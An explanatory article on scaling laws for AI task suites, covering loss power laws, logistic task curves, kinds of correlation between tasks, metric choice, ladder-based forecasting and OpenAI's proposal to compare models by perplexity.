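# Scaling laws for suites of AI tasks: when correlated tasks allow a forecast and when they spoil it

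## Scaling laws, task suites and the ways tasks can be correlated

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI system's performance to its scale, usually measured by the amount of computation used to train it, but sometimes by its size, its training data or another measure. Researchers fit the formula to existing systems, many of them small, and extrapolate to systems that nobody has built. AI companies use scaling laws to plan how to spend a training budget. Forecasters use them to estimate what future systems will be able to do, usually by predicting their scores on a task suite. A task suite is a fixed collection of tasks, such as programming problems or exam questions, on which evaluators run many systems and report one score for each system.

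The tasks in a suite often need the same skills, so a suite of 200 tasks may provide far fewer than 200 independent pieces of evidence. Its score may also stall and later jump when a forecaster had predicted smooth improvement. People call such tasks correlated, but the word covers several different situations, and forecasting depends on one of them. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how scaling curves work.

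### The power law for training loss

The best-established scaling laws concern training loss. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found that, when model size and data keep pace, loss falls as a power of training compute C:

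L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050, with C₀ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁸

The unit of C is the petaflop-day, about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 for one petaflop-day, 2.37 for ten and 2.11 for a hundred. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of about 11% from any starting point. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, which is easy to extend.

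The line cannot run on to zero, because no model can predict ordinary text perfectly. Later versions therefore add a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α, where only the excess over the floor L∞ follows a straight line on logarithmic axes. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated a version with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

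L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the last two terms are about 0.08 each. The total is 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that close to the floor, all ways of dividing compute between parameters and data become equally effective, and extrapolation stops being informative.

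Besiroglu and colleagues were correcting an earlier fit of the same formula, by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. The earlier fit put the floor at 1.69, with a confidence interval so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500. The optimisation routine had stopped too early. With hundreds of controlled runs and a smooth quantity to predict, conditions were close to ideal for a scaling law, yet the fit was still wrong while appearing very precise.

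Most forecasters also want to predict something other than loss. In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for its models and proposed loss as a common measure for AI developers. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the shift to models that reason at length.

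### Why task scores follow a different curve

A task score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a rising straight line fitted to scores will eventually cross the upper limit. Each attempt is usually graded as a pass or a fail, so the score doesn't show when a system came close. When researchers plot the success rate on a task against the logarithm of compute, they often see an S-shaped curve that is flat near zero, climbs, and flattens again near the top.

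The usual formula for the S is the logistic curve:

p(C) = 1 / (1 + e^−k(log₁₀ C − b))

Here k is the steepness and b is the task's threshold, the scale at which a system solves the task half the time. If a task has its threshold at 10²⁴ operations (b = 24) and a steepness of 3, a system trained with 10²³ operations solves it 5% of the time and one trained with 10²⁵ operations solves it 95% of the time. A system trained with 10²² operations succeeds about once in 400 attempts. A forecaster whose largest system was trained at that scale will probably see only failures, which are compatible with a threshold almost anywhere further up. Meanwhile, the training loss would have fallen by its regular 11% with each tenfold increase in operations.

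A model that guesses at random still gets some multiple-choice questions right, so the S-curve needs one more term for them. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) used a logistic curve that starts at the guessing rate (20% for five options) and rises to 100%. He fitted it to 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard suite, using parameter count as the measure of scale. Parameter count explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. The curve therefore describes the shape of the trend, but individual models can score far above or below it.

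The same curve also applies when the system is fixed and the tasks vary. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses it this way and measures a task's difficulty by the time a human needs for it. The success rate falls along a logistic curve as the tasks get longer, and the system's time horizon is the task length at which that rate crosses 50%. In both cases, the chance of success depends on the gap between the system's ability and the task's difficulty.

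Researchers disagree about how well the logistic curve describes real tasks. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found that an S-curve in log compute did about as well as a much more flexible curve on six benchmarks. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) likewise reports that a simple law links training compute directly to benchmark accuracy. By contrast, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that no simple family of curves can fit every task, and reports that a neural network trained to extrapolate scores beat logistic laws by 44% on average over 66 tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites several papers that document failed forecasts of task scores from loss.

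A curve that fits the observed scores well may still forecast poorly. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tracks a 14-billion-parameter model's scores during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and fits them with both an S-curve and a straight line in log compute. Both describe the observed range well, but only the S-curve has a ceiling, so their predictions must diverge further beyond that range.

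A suite's score is an average of such curves. To forecast it, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) uses one S-curve for each of 17 tasks, averages the curves, and converts the result to a score on the full suite. Averages tend to be easier to predict than single tasks, but the shape of the average depends on where the thresholds lie, and similar tasks may have thresholds close together. A task family is a group of tasks that are variants of one another or need nearly the same skills. The early 2026 version of METR's suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families, the largest with 20 tasks.

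A scaling law fitted to a suite of tasks depends on which tasks are in the suite. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, going from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time for systems since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

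### Four kinds of dependence

Four kinds of dependence matter when fitting a scaling law: common scaling, shared thresholds, residual correlation and related data points. All four can be present in one table of scores, and a single correlation coefficient will not separate them.

Common scaling means that scores on different tasks rise together across systems because greater scale improves them all. Suppose a small, a medium and a large system score 20%, 50% and 80% at adding fractions, and 15%, 45% and 75% at translating Finnish. The correlation is perfect, yet the tasks may have nothing in common except that more training improves both. Real suites show a good deal of common scaling. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between his 19 tasks, which fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that parameter count predicts. The drop is a rough measure of common scaling and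 probably an underestimate, because parameter count leaves out how much data a model saw and how well its developers trained it.

Common scaling helps forecasters. If compute moves all the tasks, each task gives another reading of the same trend, and errors peculiar to one task tend to cancel in the average. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) relied on this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* to predict performance on hard tasks from easy benchmarks. Nearly 80% of the variation among their models lay along a single dimension, which psychometricians would call a general factor, and within a family of models the position on it rose in step with the logarithm of compute. Common scaling helps only while the variable used in the scaling law is what raises the scores. Zhang and colleagues found that the mathematics scores attainable with a given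 amount of pretraining compute kept rising from one period to the next, so a law fitted to the earlier models using compute alone predicted scores that were too low for the later ones.

Tasks share a threshold when they need the same skill at about the same level. If ten tasks all require a system to keep track of a long table, and each has a threshold at 10²⁴ operations and the steepness used above, the suite's score rises from 5% to 95% between 10²³ and 10²⁵. If the thresholds are instead spread out, one for each factor of ten from 10²⁰ to 10²⁹, with the same steepness, the score climbs by roughly ten points per factor of ten. A forecaster who has seen the first half of that climb can make a decent guess at the second, whereas the first half of the bunched suite's climb holds almost no information.

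A high correlation between two tasks does not by itself show that they share a threshold. The most closely correlated pair in Kearns's data, at 0.93, is a task about penguins in a table and a task about coloured objects. Both involve recalling attributes from structured lists, and together with the correlation this is good evidence of a shared skill. The thresholds could still differ, since an easy and a hard version of one puzzle can rank all systems identically even if systems solve the hard one years later. A forecaster who knows that a group of tasks shares a threshold can treat the first few successes as a warning of the rest. The forecast suffers if the forecaster instead treats them as separate tasks whose thresholds will scatter.

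Residual correlation is the tendency of a particular system to pass or fail tasks together, after allowing for its overall ability and the tasks' difficulty. Suppose that, given its ability and their difficulty, a system has an even chance of solving each of two tasks. If the outcomes are independent, it has a 25% chance of solving both. If the tasks are near-copies, so that a weakness that causes failure on one also causes failure on the other, its chance of solving both is close to 50%, and so is its chance of solving neither. The expected score is the same in both cases, but the actual score varies much more when the tasks are near-copies.

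METR found what looks like a case of this in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Four of METR's tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% on them, while Opus 4.6 scored 100% on three and 86% on the other. When METR left out all its publicly available tasks, including these four, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to a little over 7, while those of most other systems changed by 5 to 10%. So Opus 4.6 did better on these few tasks than would be expected from its other results. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks. METR thinks that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems such as these, and that a few tasks can change a result a lot.

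Correlation between tasks of the same type can bias a trend line, and adding more of those tasks doesn't fix the bias because they would all push the line in the same direction. The problem is worst at the upper end, where one or two recent systems largely determine the slope and there are few other hard tasks to offset a family on which a system happens to do well.

In a table of results where each column is a task, the rows are data points, and these can be related too. METR typically has each system attempt each task eight times. Eight successes by one system on one task are much weaker evidence about AI progress than eight independent results, because whatever let the system succeed the first time was mostly still there the second. For this reason, METR tried a variant of its model that lets attempts at a task share a common success rate. Systems can also be related to each other. The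 77 models that Ruan and colleagues collected came from 21 families, each with its own efficiency at turning compute into ability. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, many entries are reworked versions of one base model and so share a single value for compute. Fifty of them at that value show how much the later stages of training can vary, but add almost no information about the slope.

A forecaster who treats every row as an independent observation will get error bars that are too narrow. The estimate can also be biased. If one developer supplies all the largest systems and is also good at the kind of task in the suite, the fitted curve will overstate the effect of scale because it includes the effect of that developer's skill.

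### When a law is predictive

Almost any S-curve will pass near the points a researcher fits it to, so a close fit is a weak test, and it is weaker still when the tasks are correlated or the systems are related. A predictive law is a scaling law that forecasts systems left out of the fit, with a stated error smaller than a simple rule would give. The simple rule might be that the next system scores the same as the last, or that scale makes no difference.

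A forecast's error has to be compared with the error of a simple guess. For the largest system in one comparison, the 17-curve forecast in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* gave a suite score of 0.3837, and the measured score was 0.3865. The error of about 0.003 is small, but if the scores of neighbouring systems differ by only 0.01, a simple guess would also have been close.

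Zhang and colleagues compared a curve in log compute with a flat line that ignores compute. For each benchmark, they drew a curve meant to lie above 98% of the models released in one period, then checked what share of the next period's models fell below it. The actual share differed from the intended one by an average of 2.2 percentage points for the curve and 3.6 for the flat line. By the definition above, the curve is a predictive law, with a modest but real advantage. But they tested it only on new models within the range of compute that the old models had covered. Forecasting systems larger than any yet built means extrapolating beyond that range, where a cluster of thresholds just past the data could distort the forecast most.

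A forecaster therefore needs to know when a suite of correlated tasks can support a scaling law that predicts the results of larger and later systems more accurately than the simple rule does. The forecaster also needs to know how to recognise, before those systems arrive, a suite that cannot support such a law.

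## Choosing the score to predict and the input to predict it from

Before fitting a curve, a forecaster has to choose which score to predict and what to predict it from. These choices partly determine whether there is a smooth curve to fit, because the same answers from the same models can show steady progress under one score and a sudden jump under another.

### Four candidate scores

Accuracy on a single task is the easiest score to interpret. Someone who wants to know when AI systems will be able to find a certain kind of software flaw can use a forecast of that task directly. But scores on single tasks are erratic. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, comparing models' scores with their loss. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement. On the others, scores got worse as the loss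 improved, rose and fell, jumped, or were too noisy to show a clear trend. Some of this irregularity comes from the experiment rather than the task. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores followed a clean trend in one team's results but rose and fell in another's, where the questions offered fewer answer choices.

The suite average is steadier than single-task scores, provided that the quirks of individual tasks are unrelated. But it doesn't show where progress came from. A rise from 40% to 50% could come from small gains on every task or from sudden success on one family of tasks.

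A third option is a latent ability, inferred from results on many tasks. It has no upper limit, so it can keep rising for a while after a suite's average has flattened near 100%. The forecaster has to assume that one or a few skills account for most of the results, and still has to convert the predicted ability into something people care about.

The score can also be continuous, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer. A continuous score shows progress that a pass-or-fail grade misses, but it requires a task with a known right answer and access to the model's probabilities. A week-long programming project has no obvious equivalent.

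### How a scoring rule can create a jump

The case for continuous measures goes back to a dispute about abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted. Performance stays near chance up to some critical scale, then rises well above chance.

A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that most of these jumps come from the way researchers grade the answers. Suppose the loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p of getting one token right is e^−loss, so it rises smoothly too. If the answer is L tokens long and the grader requires every token to be right, the chance of a pass is roughly

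accuracy ≈ p^L

For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%, which on a graph looks like an ability switching on. A grader who counts wrong tokens instead will find an average of 2.5, then 1.5, then 0.5, which is a straight line. The models are the same in both cases. (The formula treats the tokens as independent, which they aren't, but it reproduces the shape of the published jumps.)

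"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring rule creates sudden jumps in ability, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models and two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Under all-or-nothing grading, the larger models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. Scoring the same outputs by the number of errors in each answer removed the jump. Much of the apparent flatness before the jump also came from small test sets, since a test of 100 questions will usually miss a success rate of one in a thousand. With more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and picking the right option. The paper also shows that a harsh enough scoring rule can produce jumps in image models.

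Later work found jumps that a change of scoring rule doesn't remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on one body of text and tested them on 12 datasets. On eight, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, models stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then improved. For two of the four, they also tracked the probability of the right answer and found the same threshold. The shared threshold is weaker evidence than four unrelated datasets would give, because one of the four is a Chinese translation of another and the remaining two are both collections of exam questions.

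Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a different explanation. They trained the same model repeatedly from different random starting points and found that some runs acquired a skill while others did not. As models grow, the share of successful runs changes gradually, but any single series of models can show a sharp break. The same pattern appeared with continuous measures. Forecasters usually have only one run per model size, so they can't tell a real threshold from an unlucky run.

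The 2023 argument explains a good many jumps, probably including the arithmetic ones, but not all of them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, also read the literature as showing that careful choice of metric reduces the irregularity without eliminating it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability that jumps only under a pass-or-fail score should still count as emergent. For forecasting, the answer depends on who will use the forecast. A bank needs a payment system to get every digit right, so the jump matters to the bank. The sensible course is to predict the smooth quantity and then convert it to the pass-or-fail score with a formula like p^L, though this works only if the smooth quantity determines the outcome.

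### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how accuracy on multiple-choice questions is calculated, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. An evaluator first obtains the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it might have written, then divides this by the total probability of the options on offer. The option with the highest share counts as the model's choice, and the model scores 1 if that choice is right and 0 if it is wrong.

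For each question, the team measured how strongly the score at each step correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first step. That share fell to about 40% once the calculation included the other answer options, and it fell again when the score was converted to accuracy.

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and there are three wrong options. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model is right. If it all sits on one wrong option, the model is wrong. Even a perfect forecast of the 0.4 would therefore not determine the score. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this error as it would ordinary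 noise. A shift of probability between two wrong options changes the score only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, so there is no reason for the gains and losses to balance.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made jumps in performance disappear by using the Brier score, a continuous measure based on the squared error of the predicted probabilities. In the 2024 study, which all three worked on, the Brier score tracked compute no better than the score one step earlier in the calculation, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. A smooth score is therefore not always predictable enough to forecast.

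### Predicting in two steps

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, found a method that works for some tasks despite this. They wanted to predict the accuracy of two models from the open OLMo 2 series, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes (190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters), with four models of each size trained on different amounts of data, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two target models.

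The first step predicts task loss, which is the model's loss on the text of the right answers. The team used the same form of equation as for training loss, with terms for parameters and data and a floor, and fitted it to each task separately. The second step turns the task loss, L, into accuracy with an S-curve. For MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the fitted curve was

accuracy = 1.00 − 0.74 / (1 + e^−4.83(L − 0.62))

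A task loss of 0.85 gives an accuracy of 44%, and a loss of 0.75 gives 52%. The curve for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene, is more than twice as steep, so a small error in the first step can cause a much larger error in predicted accuracy there. The team fitted each curve to about 1,400 points, but these are snapshots from only 16 training runs, so they provide much less information than 1,400 independent observations would.

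The table gives the error of the combined forecast, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Task | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The first four forecasts are very good for the compute they used. When the team used the same ladder for a 32-billion-parameter model, three of those four (PIQA, Social IQa and HellaSwag) still came within 3 points. Fitting accuracy to parameters and data in one step was less reliable, and for CommonsenseQA it produced a curve that didn't depend on model size.

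Bhagia and colleagues attribute the difference between well-predicted and poorly predicted tasks mainly to noise. They measured how much the largest ladder model's task loss varied over the last ten snapshots of training. The four well-predicted tasks had the least variation, and a forecaster can check this before the large model exists. The variation is a weaker guide to the size of the error. Across ten tasks (the eight above and two that the team had left out as too noisy), it had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step, but without WinoGrande, one of the two noisy tasks, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.33.

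Noise also doesn't explain the direction of the worst errors. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are the easier and harder parts of one collection of science questions. On both, the first step predicted too high a loss, and the forecast accuracy came out 8 to 11 points too low. Because both errors are in the same direction, averaging the two tasks doesn't cancel them. When the team replaced task loss with the loss on ordinary web text, the errors on both fell to between 1 and 2.5 points, but those on HellaSwag rose to about 4 or 5. To make a real forecast, the team would have to choose which loss to use for each task before seeing the large model's results.

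The format of the questions also matters. The experiments above compared the model's loss on the text of each option, but the more usual format lists the options and asks for a letter. Small models answer at random in that format, so the team could not fit the second step to the ladder. They fitted it instead to snapshots from the target models themselves, up to halfway through training for the 7B model and a quarter of the way for the 13B. In each target, accuracy jumped on every task at the same point, around training step 70,000 for the 7B model and step 20,000 for the 13B. Presumably this was when the model learned to answer with a letter, a skill that every task required. A suite of such questions has a shared threshold that comes from its format rather than its subject matter.

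### What to predict from

Training compute has the advantage that a developer knows it before training starts, but a forecast based on compute alone assumes that everything else stays the same or changes in step with compute. A small model trained on a lot of data and a large model trained on less can use equal compute and end up with different losses, so Bhagia and colleagues used parameters and data as separate inputs. When they used compute alone, the error in predicted MMLU loss for the 7B model rose from 1.3% to 4.3%, although predictions for the two ARC tasks improved. Data quality matters too. Du and colleagues give the example of LLaMA-13B, which can beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute because of more training tokens and better filtering.

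Training loss takes some of this into account. In Du and colleagues' experiments, models with the same loss had the same scores whatever their size, as long as the training text, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the architecture were fixed. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that changing the training data substantially shifted the relation between losses on different texts, while changing the tokenizer or the architecture made little difference. So loss is a good input for predicting scores within one developer's series of models, but a doubtful one across developers.

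Researchers can reach different conclusions depending on the text they use to measure loss. In one comparison by Lourie, Hu and Cho, which of two training sets looked better for a question-answering task depended on whether they measured loss on web text or computer code.

For an untrained model, the forecaster also has to predict the loss, and a ladder of small models can get this wrong. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted loss curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models of up to 268 million. Keeping the best of 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size gave no usable scaling law. The law was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Small models are so sensitive to their training settings that poor tuning can hide a real scaling law.

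A third input is ability estimated from other tests, which Ruan and colleagues used to predict performance on hard tasks from easy benchmarks. It includes the effects of everything developers do after the main phase of training, and it works for systems whose compute is secret. It assumes that the relation between the tests will stay the same, but a developer who trains specifically for the easier tests can break that relation. Forecasters also can't use it to predict when a system of a given ability will arrive.

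Every released system has a release date, but the date is a stand-in for the combined effect of growing compute, better algorithms, better post-training (the training that follows the initial learning from text) and rising investment. Forecasting from release dates means assuming that this combination keeps improving at the same overall rate, even if the factors in it change. This can be an advantage, because a forecast from training loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while a forecast from release dates might not have. But a forecaster who has only dates can't work out what would happen if chips ran short or companies agreed to slow down.

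Progress by date is also uneven. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. A forecaster looking at the best score in early 2024 would have seen a plateau. No later model has led for even a third as long.

### OpenAI's proposal to compare developers by loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, suggests that AI developers compare their models by log-perplexity, another name for the loss per token. Developers would agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and would not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone.

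Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, measured on a sample of the company's code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came at scores below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve important open problems in mathematics.

Pachocki himself raises the most serious objection, which is that loss doesn't measure what happens after pretraining (the initial learning from text). Teaching a model to reason at length makes it far more capable without lowering its loss. Mowshowitz, who supports publishing the numbers, thinks they omit at least half of what matters. A limit on loss alone would therefore let a developer keep making its systems more capable without breaking the limit.

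The other main objection is that different developers' figures aren't comparable, partly because their tokenizers differ. Suppose a model's total loss on a file of 1,000 bytes is 200. If its tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens, the loss per token is 0.8, and if it cuts the file into 200 tokens, the loss per token is 1.0, though the prediction is equally good. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set with the same tokenizer, and reported 0.819. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that developers might instead report loss per byte, as Bhagia and colleagues did, which would largely remove the tokenizer's effect.

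It wouldn't deal with the training data, which *LLMs on the Line* suggests is the larger difficulty. Models trained on a lot of code will do well on a test made of code, however they perform on other tasks. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports that Google DeepMind researchers caution that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

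Better measurement wouldn't make loss a reliable forecast of abilities, because people matched OpenAI's loss figures to abilities only after the abilities had appeared. Pachocki acknowledges that it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He also expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the loss floor, and nobody knows where that floor is. He predicts "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

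## How shared skills change the shape of a suite's curve

The shape of a task suite's curve depends partly on which tasks people chose to include. A suite averages over perhaps a few hundred hand-picked tasks, while training loss averages over billions of predictions that nobody picked individually.

### From thresholds to the suite's score

Let x be the logarithm of training compute in powers of ten, so that x = 24 stands for 10²⁴ operations. Suppose each task follows a logistic curve with its own threshold tᵢ, and that all tasks have the same steepness k. The expected score on a suite of M tasks is the average

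S(x) = (1/M) Σ 1 / (1 + e^−k(x − tᵢ))

For a large suite, this is nearly the same as averaging the logistic curve over the distribution of thresholds, where f(t) is the density of thresholds at t:

S(x) = ∫ f(t) / (1 + e^−k(x − t)) dt

When k is large, the logistic curve is almost a switch. A system solves nearly every task whose threshold lies below x and almost none whose threshold lies above it. The integral then adds up the share of tasks with thresholds below x, which is the cumulative distribution of thresholds, F:

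S(x) ≈ F(x)

The slope of the curve at x is therefore the density of thresholds at x. If a score rises fast around 10²⁴ operations, many tasks have thresholds near 10²⁴. The rise gives no information about how many have thresholds near 10²⁶.

When tasks are less steep, S is a blurred version of F. The blur has a standard deviation of about 1.8/k, which is 0.18 powers of ten for k = 10 and 0.6 for k = 3. Clusters of thresholds closer together than this standard deviation merge into one climb, and clusters much further apart appear as separate steps.

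A suite's scaling law therefore depends partly on which tasks were chosen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale of difficulty, gives each benchmark its own S-curve and interprets the slope as a measure of how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. Scores for the same models will rise more slowly on a benchmark whose tasks vary widely in difficulty than on one whose tasks are similarly difficult.

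Shared skills affect the curve through F. Tasks that share a threshold produce a cluster in f and a step in S. Residual correlation doesn't change the expected curve, but it makes individual systems scatter more widely around it.

### Two suites that look alike

In this example, k = 10, so a task goes from 5% to 95% as compute grows about fourfold. Suite A spreads its thresholds evenly from 22 to 26. Suite B has half its thresholds at 23 and half at 25.

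| x | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 25% | 25% |
| 23.5 | 37.5% | 49.7% |
| 24 | 50% | 50% |
| 24.5 | 62.5% | 50.3% |
| 25 | 75% | 75% |
| 25.5 | 87.5% | 99.7% |

A forecaster with systems at 23, 24 and 25 sees the same three scores on both suites, and the scores lie on a straight line. Extending that line to 25.5 gives 87.5%, which is right for Suite A but 12 points too low for Suite B.

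With systems at 23.5, 24 and 24.5, the same procedure still forecasts Suite A correctly. On Suite B the forecaster sees a plateau, so the line predicts about 51% at 25.5, while the true score is 99.7%.

Better statistics wouldn't have prevented this error. The three scores on Suite B lie almost exactly on the line, so the usual error bars would be tiny. Adding hundreds of tasks with thresholds at 23 and 25 would make the scores more precise, but the forecast would be just as wrong. The forecaster needs to know that half the tasks require one skill that the models still lack, and the scores at the plateau don't show this.

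The forecast error depends on how steep the tasks are. With k = 3, Suite B scores 41%, 50% and 59% at the three middle points. The line predicts 76% at 25.5, but the true score is 91%. With k = 1, the line predicts 79% and the true score is 77%, so the clusters hardly affect the forecast.

The average score over a real suite can rise very smoothly even when progress on individual tasks is jagged. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed team ran five AI agents for 12 hours on each of 134 long tasks. The scores are plotted against the logarithm of working time rather than of training compute, but the averaging works the same way. On single tasks, the agents often got stuck for long periods and then broke through. For every agent, an S-curve accounted for at least 99.7% of the variation in the average over all tasks, and the fit improved steadily as the team averaged over more tasks. Curves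 fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining hours with a typical error of less than one point.

The team explains the S-curve with a model in which solving parts of a task helps an agent solve the rest. In that model, the average is a single S-curve only if the tasks have similar midpoints and speeds, and the team expects the law to fail where midpoints are dispersed or tasks contain strong bottlenecks. The close fit is weak evidence for this explanation because steep tasks with a bell-shaped spread of midpoints would produce nearly the same average, and four different families of S-curve fitted the data almost equally well. The score was also the best result so far, which can't fall, so any such curve would be smoother.

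### Groups with different slopes

Tasks also differ in how fast they improve. Suppose all tasks in a suite have their threshold at 24, but half have a steepness of 10 and the other half a steepness of 1. The suite scores 6% at x = 22, 13% at 23 and 19% at 23.5. Extending the last two points gives 25% at 24, but the true score is 50%. The score reaches 81% at 24.5, then rises more slowly, taking another 1.5 powers of ten to reach 94%. Nearly all the early progress comes from the less steep tasks, and it can't be used to predict when the steeper ones will improve.

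A common remedy is to plot log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, which turns a logistic curve into a straight line. This would straighten the curve for each half of the suite separately, but it doesn't straighten the curve for the average, whose log-odds rise by 0.9 per power of ten between 10^22 and 10^23 and by 2.9 per power of ten just before the threshold.

Power laws also bend when mixed. Imagine a loss with two equal parts, one of which halves with each tenfold increase in compute while the other falls by 10%. The total falls by 30% with the first tenfold increase, 24% with the second and 19% with the third, and the rate approaches 10% as the slower part makes up more of the total. A straight line fitted to the early points on logarithmic axes would predict too low a loss at higher compute. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *How Do Large Language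 Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that a mixture of this kind may be why researchers often get better forecasts by leaving out the smallest models.

### Tasks that need many steps

A task can have a high threshold even if every step in it is easy. If a single error is fatal, a system that gets each of N independent steps right with probability p succeeds with probability p^N, as in all-or-nothing grading. With 20 steps, a per-step success rate of 0.90 gives a 12% chance of success, 0.95 gives 36% and 0.99 gives 82%. In a long task this jump in success is often real rather than an effect of the grading, because a program with one fatal bug doesn't run.

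Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A system with p = 0.99 can manage about 69 steps at a success rate of one half, and a system with p = 0.999 can manage about 693. The difference between these systems would look negligible on a test of single steps.

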